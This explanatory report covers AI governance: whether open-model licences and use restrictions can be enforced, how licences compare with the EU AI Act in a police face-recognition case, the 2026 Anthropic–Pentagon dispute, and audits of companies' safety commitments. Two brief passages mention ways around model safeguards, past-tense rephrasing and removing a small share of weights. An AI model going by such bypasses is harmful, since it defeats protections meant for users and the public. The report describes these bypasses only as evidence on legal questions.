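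The California judge relied on a separate rule, conflict pre-emption, which bars claims that obstruct the purposes of copyright law. The judge objected to a "massive regime of adhesive terms" that X imposed on hundreds of millions of users. The same objection could apply to a popular model's licence. But the judge also said that copyright law should not displace state privacy laws, because they protect a different interest.

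Behavioural restrictions could benefit from similar reasoning. Henderson and Lemley expect courts to enforce them more readily than bans on using a model's output to train a rival, which are much closer to copyright. A ban on impersonation protects people's identity, and BLOOM's ban on discrimination protects equal treatment. The most specific restrictions, and those furthest from copying, have the best chance of being enforced.

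Developers have another possible answer, because Henderson and Lemley's two main arguments partly conflict. If weights are purely functional, a court might decide that they fall outside the subject matter of copyright, so copyright law would not displace the licence's contract terms. The Eleventh Circuit reasoned this way about ideas in *Dunlap v. G&L Holding Group* (2004). Henderson and Lemley consider that decision mistaken and hope other courts will ignore it.

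### Laws against hacking and circumvention

Two federal laws that restrict access do not help enforce a licence against someone who downloads weights from a public page. That person has neither bypassed technical measures that control access to copyrighted works, which the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA) forbids, nor gained unauthorised access to a computer, which the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act forbids.

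A developer could argue that its safety training is a technical measure and that removing it is illegal. Henderson and Lemley doubt that safeguards this fragile would count, because users have got past some of them by putting a request in the past tense. In 2024 the Copyright Office also said that bypassing a model's safeguards is not circumvention under the DMCA.

The Supreme Court's decision in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021) made the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act much less useful to developers. The Court held that people who are allowed to use a system do not violate the Act merely by using that system for a forbidden purpose. The employer in the example already has all of BLOOM on its own computers, so it has not broken into anything.

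### What developers have done

When Henderson and Lemley published their article in June 2025, they knew of no developer that had sued for damages or an injunction over its terms of use. Companies had only suspended accounts and sent warnings and takedown requests. In March 2023, for example, Meta used a separate part of the DMCA to ask the code-sharing site GitHub to remove unofficial copies of its first Llama model. Meta eventually gave up as the copies spread and people contested its requests.

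Developers had many opportunities to sue, because people have used Stable Diffusion and similar models to make sexual images of real people without their consent, which the licences almost always prohibit. In August 2024 San Francisco's city attorney sued the owners of websites that used modified open models to make such images. The city relied on California's unfair competition law, so its case did not depend on a licence.

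Large developers can afford lawyers, so cost alone does not explain why they have not sued. Henderson and Lemley suggest that many would make unsympathetic plaintiffs, because they trained their own models on other people's websites, sometimes in breach of those websites' terms. Winning could also backfire by helping the websites enforce their terms against AI companies. Losing would show that the developer's licence was unenforceable, and the developer could no longer use the threat of suing.

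Meta has since sent a legal notice to Heretic, a small open-source project for language models that people run on their own computers. *Meta Sends Legal Notice to Heretic, an Open-Source LLM Project* reports that the notice probably concerns Llama's licence, but the full claims are not public. A notice is only a demand, so it does not test whether the licence is enforceable.

Even a successful lawsuit might achieve little. Contract damages normally compensate the party that sues, and BigScience loses no money when an employer rejects a qualified woman. An injunction could stop the employer from using BLOOM, but the employer could switch to a model without restrictions. As Dodds argues in *Behavioural use licensing won’t fix the negative impacts of AI*, withdrawing permission does not remedy harm that has already happened.

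### How EU law might differ

The EU, unlike the US, has a database right. It protects a substantial investment in collecting, checking or presenting data, even if the work involved no creativity. It is doubtful that this right covers model weights, because the law defines a database as a collection of independent items that people can access individually, and a single weight has no meaning on its own. Copyright in weights is also doubtful in Europe. Henderson and Lemley cite a 2021 article by Begoña Gonzalez Otero that makes an argument about EU law similar to theirs.

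Contract claims may have a better chance in the EU, which has no direct equivalent to the US pre-emption of state law by federal law. In *Ryanair v PR Aviation* (2015), a website had taken flight data from Ryanair's site despite terms forbidding this. The EU's Court of Justice held that the EU's database law does not prevent a company from using a contract to restrict the use of an unprotected database. National law still determines whether the terms are valid.

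A developer whose user clicked "I agree" might therefore be able to enforce the licence in Europe but not in New York. But the contract would not bind people who had never accepted it.

European courts can also award substantial damages when copyright clearly exists. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues, 2026) cites *Entr'Ouvert v. Orange* (2024), in which a French appeal court awarded such damages for breach of the GPL, an open-source licence. The case concerned ordinary software, in which copyright is much better established than in model weights.

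### How often licence terms get lost

Researchers led by James Jewitt at Queen's University in Canada have done two large audits of what happens to licence terms when applications on GitHub use models from Hugging Face.

| | 2025 audit | 2026 audit |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Does an application's licence conflict with the model's? | Does a model include the text of its own licence? |
| Licences checked | Many kinds, including those with use restrictions | Only MIT, Apache 2.0 and BSD, which have no use restrictions |
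| Number checked | 362,424 links between models and applications | 4,077 models |
| Main result | 35.5% of links had a conflict | 95.8% of models lacked the full text |

For the earlier audit, Jewitt, Li and colleagues (2025), in *From Hugging Face to GitHub*, selected 9,112 models with more than 20 likes on Hugging Face. They searched GitHub for Python programs that mentioned these models and analysed the code to confirm that each program used one. They then scanned each application's files for licences and compared these with the model's licence.

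In 85 per cent of the conflicts, the model had a machine-learning licence, a category that includes licences with use restrictions, and the application had a permissive licence such as MIT. These cases made up about 30 per cent of all the links. Only 0.4 per cent of links from models with machine-learning licences led to an application that kept such a licence.

The 35.5 per cent figure depends heavily on how the researchers read the licences. They assumed that an application must include the model's original terms, even if its own code has a different licence. When they used the rules behind an EU licensing tool designed for ordinary software, the rate fell to 3.2 per cent.

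Some conflicts may also not be breaches, because an application can contain only a model's name and download the weights from Hugging Face when someone runs it. The application's MIT licence then covers its own code, and its developer may never have distributed the model. The audit is better evidence that restrictions are often missing where the next user would look for them. Many of these omissions would be easy to fix, since the researchers' software could suggest a compatible licence for 86 per cent of the conflicts.

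For the 2026 audit, Jewitt and colleagues traced 124,278 supply chains, each linking a dataset, a model trained on it and an application that used the model. They selected the 28,724 chains in which all three carried an MIT, Apache 2.0 or BSD label, and checked whether the files contained the licence text and a copyright notice. The 95.8 per cent figure covers the 4,077 models in these chains. Most had a label such as "MIT" on their Hugging Face page but did not include the licence text.

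By contrast, 92 per cent of the GitHub applications included the licence text. Jewitt and colleagues suggest that the platforms' designs partly explain the difference, because GitHub users conventionally add a licence file, while Hugging Face treats the licence mainly as a label. Of 462 datasets and models from 15 prominent organisations, only seven (1.5 per cent) had both the licence text and a copyright notice, compared with 2.3 per cent of all the datasets checked and 3.2 per cent of all the models.

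None of these models was labelled with a behavioural-use licence, so the audit does not directly measure how often use restrictions disappear. But it does show how developers treat the much simpler duty in the MIT licence, which is a few paragraphs long and requires little more than keeping its text and copyright notice with the software. Developers who neglect this duty seem unlikely to write BLOOM's 13 restrictions into a customer's contract.

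*Hidden Licensing Risks in the LLMware Ecosystem* (2026) reports at least one licence conflict in 52 per cent of the supply chains it examined for software built on language models. Some of the conflicts involved Llama 2's licence or an OpenRAIL. In *Current Model Licensing Practices Are Dragging Us into a Quagmire*, Duan, Du and colleagues (2025) blame licensing problems on a lack of standard licences and propose a new set. Standard wording would help developers who want to comply, but it would have no effect on developers who don't read the licence.

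### What a licence can do without a lawsuit

Dodds also objects that "bad actors can and will ignore licences". Vague wording is another problem. Dodds criticises a sample clause from Contractor and colleagues that forbids spreading "untrustworthy information, lies or propaganda" and requires "countermeasures" if this happens by accident. The clause leaves unclear who decides what is untrustworthy and which countermeasures are enough. A cautious charity might therefore avoid a useful project that the developer would have welcomed, and a propagandist could claim to comply by insisting that every story was true.

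Supporters reply that cautious organisations will comply whether or not a court would enforce the licence. Henderson and Lemley accept that a company may obey a restriction it could defeat in court, because litigation is slow and expensive. If there is a serious risk of a dispute, a bank's lawyers can tell the bank to choose another model without knowing whether their local court follows *ProCD*.

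Earlier research on other contracts offers some evidence that terms can still deter people after the law has made them void. Newman and Sawicki (2026) cite this research in *The Terms and Conditions of Generative AI*, and found terms attached to all 86 AI tools they sampled.

Social norms can also encourage compliance. Henderson and Lemley cite research showing that people feel they should keep to contracts even when the law would not enforce them. They also mention a news report that a prominent researcher left Google because it had trained a model on GPT-4's output, which OpenAI's terms forbid. (Google denied training its chatbot on such data.) But that term is a rule against competition, so the case does not show that developers feel as strongly about behavioural restrictions.

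Platforms can act without waiting for a court. If GitHub or Hugging Face removes a model that breaks its original licence, fewer people will find it. But removal does not affect the copies people already have, as Meta discovered with Llama.

Legal doubt can also deter researchers without stopping criminals. Llama 3.2's policy forbids users to remove the model's safety measures and makes no exception for good-faith research, so a university laboratory might decide not to test how easily someone could remove them.

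Henderson and Lemley recommend that legislatures ban harmful uses directly and that developers rely more on technical safeguards. Technical safeguards currently offer little protection for open-weight models, because researchers have disabled such safeguards by removing 3 per cent of a model's weights. Direct bans are more promising for cases like the CV-sorting tool, because discrimination law can give a rejected applicant her own claim against the employer, whether or not the employer accepted BLOOM's licence.

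## How do principles, licences and laws differ in practice?

A licence can forbid more than the law does and can apply in countries the law does not reach. But the developer has to enforce it, and a customer who dislikes the terms can choose another model. Some laws now rely on private terms, for instance by requiring developers to put certain conditions in their contracts. In 2026 two US courts reached opposite conclusions after the government blacklisted Anthropic, which had refused to drop two restrictions on military use of its models.

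### One product under five kinds of rule

Suppose a French firm uses an open-weight model that can analyse images to build a system for the police. The system compares faces in the street with a watch list and alerts an officer within seconds of a match. The firm wants to sell it in France, Britain and Brazil.

A principle gives the firm little guidance. Under the UK's fairness principle, the system would be a concern if it misidentified black people more often than white people. But the principle does not settle whether the police should scan crowds. Anyone can accuse the firm of ignoring the principle, though the firm can still sell the system.

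A voluntary commitment can be more precise. Companies that signed the Safe Face Pledge, which is now inactive, promised not to sell face analysis to police for enforcing criminal law unless a legislature had publicly considered the potential harms and authorised the use. But the pledge covered only companies that chose to sign.

A licence can ban the use outright. Edge Impulse, which makes tools for running AI on small devices, forbids "real-time remote biometric identification in publicly accessible spaces for law enforcement" in its *Responsible AI License*. If the French firm's model came with this clause, using the system would break the licence in all three countries.

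The wording closely follows a ban in the EU's AI Act, but leaves out the Act's exceptions. It also doesn't cover police searches of recorded footage, because those don't identify people in real time. In another version of its licence, Edge Impulse rules out activities "associated with identifying criminal activity", which would probably cover recorded footage too.

The developer would face the usual legal obstacles, such as doubts about whether copyright protects model weights. Evidence would be easier to find than for a CV-sorting tool used inside an office, because police forces often buy equipment through public tenders and install cameras in plain view. The developer would still have to show that the system contains its model.

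The Allen Institute for AI (AI2), an American non-profit laboratory, wrote a family of licences that rely less on lawsuits. It calls community norms its "primary enforcement tools". A user who breaks a use restriction has 30 days to fix the breach, after which AI2 may end the licence and name the user on its website. A supplier that depends on public contracts might fear being named more than a claim for damages.

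AI2's licence terms also depend on how risky it considers each model or dataset. If AI2 rated a face-matching model as high-risk, the French firm could adapt it for internal use but could not sell the result. For less risky models, the firm would have to publish a short report on the intended use of its version. The report could alert AI2 to a product meant for police, though AI2 admits it relies on people to fill it in honestly.

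If the firm had rented a model from Microsoft instead of downloading one, Microsoft could close its account. In 2024 Microsoft's terms for its Azure OpenAI service banned face recognition by or for US police departments, according to Biometric Update's *Microsoft further limits law enforcement use of its facial recognition*. Stuff, a technology site, quoted a clause that also barred police anywhere in the world from using mobile cameras, such as those on officers' uniforms, to identify people in real time in uncontrolled settings.

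The AI Act bans police from using live face identification in public places, with exceptions. Police may use it to search for a particular missing person or trafficking victim, to prevent a terrorist attack or an imminent threat to life, or to find someone suspected of a serious crime listed in the Act. These exceptions apply only in member states that have passed a law allowing them. The police must normally get permission from a court or an independent authority first. In an emergency they can start immediately and request permission within 24 hours, but if permission is refused, they must stop and delete the data.

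This ban covers only the use of the system, so the French firm may still build and sell it. From December 2027, the firm will have the duties of a provider of high-risk systems for those it sells in the EU. A campaigner quoted in Truthout's *EU's AI Act Falls Short* complained that the Act does not ban the export of harmful AI, and the firm's sale to Brazil illustrates the problem.

| Instrument | Rule for the system | Who can act | Evidence needed | Possible result |
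|---|---|---|---|---|
| Principle (UK fairness principle) | Treat people fairly | Anyone, through criticism | None | Embarrassment |
| Voluntary commitment (Safe Face Pledge) | No sales to police for criminal enforcement unless a legislature approves | The press and the public | A sale by a company that signed | Bad publicity |
| Licence (Edge Impulse's clause) | No live identification in public places for police | The developer | Proof that the system contains the model and that police use it live | Loss of the licence, publicity, perhaps a lawsuit |
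| Service contract (Microsoft's 2024 terms) | No face recognition for US police; limits on mobile cameras worldwide | Microsoft | Signs of forbidden use | Loss of access |
| Law (AI Act) | No live identification in public places by police, with exceptions | National authorities and courts | Records that authorities can demand | An order to stop, deletion of data, possibly a fine |

The law also gives more recourse to people whom the police scan. They can complain to a national authority and may have rights under older laws. In *Glukhin v. Russia* (2023), the European Court of Human Rights held that Russia had violated the rights of a peaceful protester whom police arrested in the Moscow metro, apparently with the help of live face recognition. A breach of the pledge or the licence would not by itself have given him a claim.

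The licence is nevertheless stricter than the AI Act. With a court's permission, police in an EU country could lawfully search a railway station's cameras for a kidnapped child, but the licence would forbid it. Some campaigners think the Act permits too much. Ella Jakubowska of European Digital Rights, quoted by Truthout, said the EU had "taken steps to legalize live public facial recognition across the bloc". A developer that agrees can impose a stricter rule on its own model, but a private company is then overriding an elected legislature's choice about its own police.

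The licence would also apply in Britain and Brazil, where the AI Act does not bind the police. This matters in practice because London's Metropolitan Police already uses live face recognition. The licence's effect in either country would depend on the local courts and on whether the firm could find an equally good model without the restriction.

### Laws that rely on private terms

California's AI Transparency Act, passed in 2024, makes developers enforce some of their own contracts. Developers of widely used systems that generate images, video or audio must put a hidden mark in the output that identifies it as AI-generated. If a developer licenses such a system to another company, the contract must require the company to keep the marking function working. If the developer learns that the company has disabled it, the developer must revoke the licence within 96 hours, and the company must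 then stop using the system. Developers that break the Act face penalties of $5,000 per violation per day. A 2025 amendment delayed the Act's start to August 2026.

The statute fixes two weaknesses of an ordinary licence. The developer cannot overlook a known breach just because enforcement is inconvenient. The other company must stop because the statute requires it, whether or not the developer owns copyright in the weights.

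However, the scheme is a poor fit for some open-weight models. The Apache 2.0 licence does not require anyone to keep a marking function, and the copyright permission it grants is irrevocable. A developer that has published an image generator under it may be unable to revoke the licence as California requires.

The EU's AI Act mainly treats developers' private terms as information to be disclosed. Developers of general-purpose models must include the licence and any acceptable use policy in the documentation they prepare for the AI Office and for companies that build on the model. A company that supplies software to an insurer, for example, can therefore check which uses are forbidden before it designs a product. The Act does not require developers to have an acceptable use policy or specify what such a policy should forbid.

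A private term can also change a company's duties under the Act. If somebody turns an ordinary AI system into a high-risk one, the original provider must normally cooperate by supplying information and technical help. The provider does not have this duty if it has clearly specified that nobody may make such a change, even if a customer ignores that term.

China's Interim Measures also rely on private terms, because they require providers to sign service agreements with registered users. An American company can usually choose whether to enforce its usage policy, but a Chinese provider that ignores illegal use is itself breaking the law. The agreement gives the provider a contractual basis for cutting off offending users, and the government does not have to deal with each one separately.

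### When may an open-source licence restrict use?

The EU has also had to decide how many restrictions a licence can contain and still count as open source, because developers of open-source models can avoid some of the AI Act's documentation duties. By a standard estimate, training BLOOM took about 4 × 10^23 operations and training the largest Llama 2 model about 8 × 10^23. Both figures are high enough for the models to count as general-purpose under the Commission's rule of thumb, but far too low to trigger the presumption of systemic risk, which would rule out the exemption.

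The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) start from a strict position. Under paragraph 80, a licence should allow use without any restrictions except terms on crediting the developer and on how people share the model. Paragraph 83 lists terms that disqualify a licence:

- limits to non-commercial or research use;
- bans on sharing the model or its components;
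- restrictions that depend on the number of users;
- separate commercial licences for specific uses.

Paragraph 84 then allows "specific, safety-oriented terms". A licence may reasonably restrict uses that would pose a significant risk to public safety, security or fundamental rights. The restrictions must be proportionate to the risk and based on objective criteria that do not unfairly target particular groups of users.

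| Test | BLOOM's licence | Llama 2's licence |
|---|---|---|
| Allows commercial use (paragraph 83) | Yes | Yes, for most companies |
| Allows sharing (paragraph 83) | Yes | Yes |
| Has no limit based on user numbers (paragraph 83) | Passes | Fails, because of the 700 million threshold |
| Restricts use only for safety (paragraph 84) | Mostly | No, because it also bans using the model to improve rival language models |
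| Keeps restrictions proportionate and objective (paragraph 84) | Doubtful for some clauses | Doubtful for some clauses |

Llama 2's licence fails because of the terms that protect Meta's business. The user threshold is still a restriction based on scale, even though Meta counted users only in the month before the release. The ban on developing weapons would probably have been acceptable, since it addresses a serious risk to public safety.

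BLOOM's licence meets paragraph 83, but it is less clear whether it meets paragraph 84. The ban on discrimination protects a fundamental right. The ban on interpreting medical results is more doubtful, because it applies even to a well-tested tool that a doctor supervises. BigScience also forbids using the model to "disparage" others, which is hardly an objective criterion. Its right to restrict forbidden uses remotely may also be a problem, because under paragraph 80 the licence should guarantee that the provider will not use its intellectual property rights to restrict use.

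BLOOM's flow-down clause is probably acceptable. Under paragraph 82, people who modify a model should be able to share their version on different terms, including closed ones. But the Commission allows the conditions in paragraph 80, which include a duty to share on "the same or comparable terms".

BigScience therefore has a reasonable but uncertain case for the exemption. The Commission does not explain whether one excessive clause disqualifies a whole licence. A cautious developer could write fewer and narrower restrictions. A ban on police use of live face identification should be among the easiest to justify, because EU legislators treat this use as a threat to fundamental rights. The developer might still have to explain why its ban has no exception for finding missing children.

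The European Commission's guidelines are less strict than the Open Source Initiative's definition, which allows no restrictions on what software is used for. A licence could therefore count as open source under the guidelines but not under the definition that most software developers use. The EU's Court of Justice could also take a stricter view than the Commission.

### The Pentagon's demand for "any lawful use"

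In 2026 Anthropic's attempt to impose stricter limits than the law on the use of its Claude models led to a dispute with the US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Anthropic's terms allowed the military to use Claude to analyse foreign intelligence and even for offensive cyber operations, but not for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare.

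These limits were purely contractual. Anthropic could not enforce them technically or directly see how the Pentagon used its models. The Pentagon did not treat the terms as a security problem at first. It granted Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance while the terms were in place, and in July 2025 awarded the company an agreement worth up to $200 million.

That autumn the Pentagon asked Anthropic to replace all its restrictions with permission for "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept the two on surveillance and autonomous warfare. On 9 January 2026, Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth told officials in a memo to put an "any lawful use" clause in every contract for AI services.

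Anthropic argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare. It also argued that AI had made possible new kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. If so, permitting "any lawful use" would allow these kinds of surveillance until legislators prohibit them.

The Pentagon held that a supplier should not have a veto over military decisions. Thayer (2026) defends this view in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, written for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank aligned with Trump. Thayer accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but argues that a supplier of critical AI creates uncertainty for the military if it reserves control over lawful uses. This is a serious concern for a commander who depends on the model, although the commander could avoid the problem by choosing another supplier beforehand.

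On 24 February Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept the Pentagon's terms. If it refused, he would designate the company a "supply chain risk" and cut it off from government work. He also said he might use the Defense Production Act to make Anthropic supply Claude without the restrictions. He was threatening to treat the company as either a danger to national security or essential to it.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, publicly refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth announced the designation and declared that no military contractor could do any business with Anthropic, even on unrelated work. More than a hundred business customers contacted Anthropic with questions and doubts.

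The Pentagon kept negotiating even after Hegseth formally signed the designation. The next day, 4 March, the official leading the talks emailed Anthropic about a new contract and wrote that "we are very close here".

### Two courts disagree

Hegseth had relied on two different laws, so Anthropic challenged the designation in two courts on 9 March. In California, Judge Rita Lin temporarily blocked the government's measures later that month. On 27 August, she ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims.

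Lin found that the government had violated the First Amendment's protection of free speech by punishing Anthropic for criticising it in public. Anthropic's restrictions had been in place for two years without anyone calling the company a security risk. Hegseth raised that possibility only after the dispute had reached the press, and the penalties came the day after Amodei's public refusal. Lin also found that the government had denied Anthropic due process and exceeded its powers under the law on supply chain risks, which Congress wrote to address threats such as sabotage.

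The government had also changed its account of the danger. The Pentagon first warned that Anthropic might shut Claude down or alter it during a military operation. But the evidence showed that Anthropic could not access a model after the military installed it. The government then argued that Anthropic might tamper with a future version. It conceded that Claude itself was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings are hard to inspect.

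The judgment did not make Anthropic's restrictions binding on the Pentagon. Lin wrote that the department was "undisputedly free to select the AI vendor of its choice". It could have ended the contract and bought from a company with looser terms, and Amodei had offered to help with the move. But the government could not lawfully retaliate against Anthropic with a government-wide ban and a boycott by contractors.

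On 25 September the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, voted two to one to uphold the designation under the other law. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that the majority rejected the retaliation claim and found the designation reasonable. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote of the "deeply sobering prospect" that overly constrained models might shut down and cause military operations to fail.

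Much of the disagreement was about the word "manipulate". CCIA, a technology trade association that had filed a brief supporting Anthropic, explains in *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the law defines a supply chain risk partly as the risk that someone will manipulate a product to deny or disrupt its operation. The majority held that this does not require bad intent, so a company's actions could make it a risk even if its motives were good.

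Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that Congress had meant deliberate, deceptive acts by hostile people. Henderson wrote that the majority's reading makes a contractor a risk as soon as it is willing and able to enforce restrictions that the department finds unreasonable. This objection is persuasive because a saboteur hides a flaw from the buyer, while a supplier that proposes a contract term lets the buyer read and reject it. The majority's concern about unexpected shutdowns is a good reason to test a model carefully or buy a different one, but a weaker reason to put an open disagreement over terms in the same category as sabotage.

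The designation upheld in Washington keeps Anthropic out of military contracts, while Lin's ruling blocks the wider ban on federal use and the boycott by contractors. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. The case was still open in mid-November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the full court will probably agree to rehear it, because it has reversed pro-government rulings in three major cases since 2018. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* reported in August that the government was expected to appeal against Lin's decision.

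Congress could settle part of the dispute. In July 2026 a defence spending bill included language to stop the Pentagon from designating an American company as a supply chain risk for declining contract terms, according to *Dispatch from Anthropic v. Department of War Summary Judgment* (2026). That would protect developers who insist on restrictions, but the Pentagon could still buy from their competitors. Congress would have to ban mass surveillance to keep the Pentagon from using any company's AI for it.

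## Did companies keep the promises they made in 2023?

By the end of 2024, companies had published evidence that they were keeping about half of the promises they had made to the White House. They had published the least evidence about how they protected model weights. At a summit in Seoul in 2024, companies made more specific promises, including one to publish a safety policy by early 2025. Eight of the 20 signatories did not fully keep that promise. Four leading developers have since weakened promises to pause development if their models became too dangerous.

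### Scoring the White House promises

There is no official monitoring, so the best evidence comes from outsiders. Wang and colleagues scored all 16 signatories using only what each company had deliberately published by 31 December 2024, including blog posts, research papers, safety policies and the documents that accompany new models. They ignored leaks and news reports. Two researchers separately answered 30 questions about each company. They agreed on 76 per cent of the 480 answers, and the whole team discussed the rest.

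Companies' scores varied widely around the average of 53 per cent. OpenAI did best with 83 per cent, ahead of Anthropic (80), Google (77) and Microsoft (73). Apple came last with 13 per cent, although it had signed only five months before the cut-off.

| Promise | Questions | Average score | One result behind the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label AI-generated images, video and audio | 4 | 92% | Companies whose main models make no such content got full marks |
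| Publish reports on models | 7 | 64% | All 16 described their models' abilities; five published tests for dangers such as weapons |
| Research risks to society | 4 | 55% | Only Google and Inflection showed that they had empowered their safety teams |
| Share information | 4 | 53% | Only Anthropic and OpenAI showed that they shared non-public information with the government |
| Red-team models | 3 | 35% | Only Anthropic and OpenAI covered every danger on the White House's list |
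| Help with society's greatest problems | 3 | 35% | No company did enough to help the public understand AI |
| Reward outsiders who report flaws | 2 | 34% | Eight companies scored zero |
| Protect unreleased weights | 3 | 23% | Ten companies scored zero |

The high score for labelling is misleading because half the companies had no relevant models and passed automatically. The other eight averaged 84 per cent, which is still higher than the average for any other promise.

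Only nine companies got the point for working on problems such as cancer, although that promise looked almost impossible to break. Wang and colleagues gave no credit for ordinary business, such as Amazon's sale of services to companies that use AI to develop drugs.

To score the promise about weights, the researchers turned its wording into three questions.

| Question | Companies with public evidence |
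|---|---|
| Does the company keep the weights in a secure environment? | Amazon, Anthropic, Microsoft, OpenAI |
| Does it have a programme to detect insider threats? | Anthropic |
| Does it limit access to staff who need the weights for their jobs? | Google, Microsoft, OpenAI |

Palantir also got all three points, because it does not appear to develop frontier models and so has no such weights to protect. Without those points, the average falls from 23 to 17 per cent and 11 companies score zero. Wang and colleagues give the 17 per cent figure in their summary.

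### When silence counts as failure

The scores measure what companies disclosed, which may differ from what they did. A company with excellent security gets no points for it if it tells nobody. Anthropic had publicly described its tools for managing access, but lost the point on access because it had not specifically said that only staff who needed the model weights could reach them.

Some secrecy about security is sensible, since a detailed account could help a thief. But at least one company disclosed enough to satisfy each of the three questions, so the others could probably have disclosed more without much risk.

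The method can also be too generous, because Wang and colleagues gave credit for a helpful step even if the company also did something that worked against it. Meta got the point for protecting children because it works with two child-protection groups, although the encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some abuse.

The researchers also had to make debatable judgements where promises were vague. For example, they decided that Microsoft's series about AI with the comedian Trevor Noah did not count as helping citizens to understand the technology, because it was a one-off.

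Even a complete record of what the companies did would not show which actions resulted from their promises. For instance, every company described its models' abilities, but a company that wants to sell a model would do this anyway. To estimate the effect of signing, researchers would need to know what the signatories did beforehand, or compare them with similar companies that had not signed. Wang and colleagues scored the signatories once and did not score any other companies.

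### Why the Forum's members scored higher

The six members of the Frontier Model Forum took the top six places. They averaged 74 per cent, while the other ten companies averaged 41 per cent. Members earned some of these points by belonging to the forum, because membership counted as evidence for two of the 30 questions, both about sharing information. Those two questions can explain at most 7 of the 33 percentage points between the groups.

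Selection probably explains much of the rest. The Forum admits only developers that already have safety processes, and the White House wrote its promises largely with such companies in mind. The Forum's technical reports may also have helped members keep their promises, but the scores don't measure this help separately from the advantages members already had.

The seven companies that signed in July 2023 also did better than the eight that joined that September, averaging 69 per cent against 45 per cent. Wang and colleagues doubt that the extra time explains the gap, since both groups had more than 15 months before the cut-off. They suggest that the promises fitted the first group's existing practices better.

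These two patterns are really one, because six of the seven early signers are the Forum's members. The seventh, Inflection, scored 37 per cent, below the average for the September group. Signing early does not seem to have helped Inflection, which lacked the Forum members' other advantages.

### Safety policies and the Seoul deadline

Some developers also wrote their own policies for extreme risks. Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that the policy defined levels of dangerous ability and the safeguards each level required. If a model was about to reach the next level before the safeguards were ready, Anthropic would pause the model's development and deployment. OpenAI and Google DeepMind also adopted policies for extreme risks.

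At the Seoul summit, governments asked other companies to do the same. The UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) dates the agreement to 21 May 2024. Sixteen companies signed at first, and the total later rose to 20. They promised to set thresholds for intolerable risk and to explain how they would stay below them. They also promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not stay below the thresholds, as *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) quotes the text. According to the law firm Freshfields, they agreed to publish details of their thresholds before the next summit, in France in early 2025.

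This promise was easier to check than most of the White House ones, because a company had either published a policy by the deadline or not. METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, keeps a list in *Frontier AI Safety Policies*. The December 2025 version is below.

| What the company had published | Companies |
|---|---|
| A safety policy for severe risks | Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google DeepMind, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, Nvidia, OpenAI, xAI |
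| Something narrower | IBM (a summary of its existing practices), Samsung (a policy for AI that runs on devices) |
| Neither | 01.AI, Inflection, MiniMax, Mistral, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu AI |

The same six companies were missing from METR's March 2025 list of the policies, published soon after the deadline, despite nine months of public embarrassment. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) found that Zhipu, now called Z.ai, still had no policy in mid-2026 and urged Mistral to publish one.

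The deadline seems to have produced some new information. Cohere, Meta and Nvidia all scored zero for protecting model weights in the study of the White House promises, which covered evidence up to a few weeks before the French summit. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* later found that 11 of the 12 policies covered the security of weights, so at least two of those three companies had addressed the subject.

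The policies are often vague. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored the 12 policies against 65 criteria based on risk management in fields such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, at 34 per cent, and Cohere lowest, at 8 per cent. The median was 18 per cent.

The researchers acknowledge that these criteria are demanding for a young industry. But a company that combined the best practices from all 12 policies would score 54 per cent, so most could improve by copying one another. For example, only G42, from Abu Dhabi, had a formal committee of managers to oversee risk, and only Anthropic described a dedicated risk executive in any detail.

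Some of the lowest scores were for defining how much risk a company would accept, the point that mattered most at Seoul. Every company scored below 25 per cent on it. Many used words such as "severe" without saying how they would measure severity. Companies also tended to write that they "may consider" steps such as pausing, which makes the promise very hard to break. Several judged their own risks relative to those of competitors, so the whole industry could relax its standards together without any company breaching its policy.

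Stelling and colleagues graded what companies wrote, and a company may be more careful in practice than its policy requires. But none of the 12 companies promised to let outside evaluators report their findings without interference, so the public may have trouble finding out how careful they actually are.

### Transparency and safety grades

Two recurring indices track developers more broadly. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (December 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 questions about how they build their models, what the models can do and how people use them. The average score was 37 out of 100 in 2023, 58 in 2024 and 40 in 2025.

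The fall is hard to interpret, partly because the researchers changed their questions in 2025, as Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* notes. AlgeriaTech's *The Most Capable Models Are Now the Most Opaque* reports that Meta dropped from 60 to 31 and Mistral from 55 to 18, and the new questions seem unlikely to fully explain drops that large.

The Forum's members had led on the White House promises but placed only in the middle of this index. The researchers suggest that large companies want to avoid an embarrassing score but have little reason to aim for a high one. A company can also be very open about how it builds models while saying little about how it would handle a dangerous one. IBM, for example, came first with 95, but it had scored only 53 per cent on the White House promises and had not published a safety policy for severe risks.

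The Future of Life Institute's index focuses more on danger. For the July 2026 edition, seven experts used evidence available by 3 June to grade nine companies on 37 indicators, including risk assessment, harm already done and plans for extreme risks.

| Company | Grade in December 2025 | Grade in July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ |
| OpenAI | C+ | C |
| Google DeepMind | C | C |
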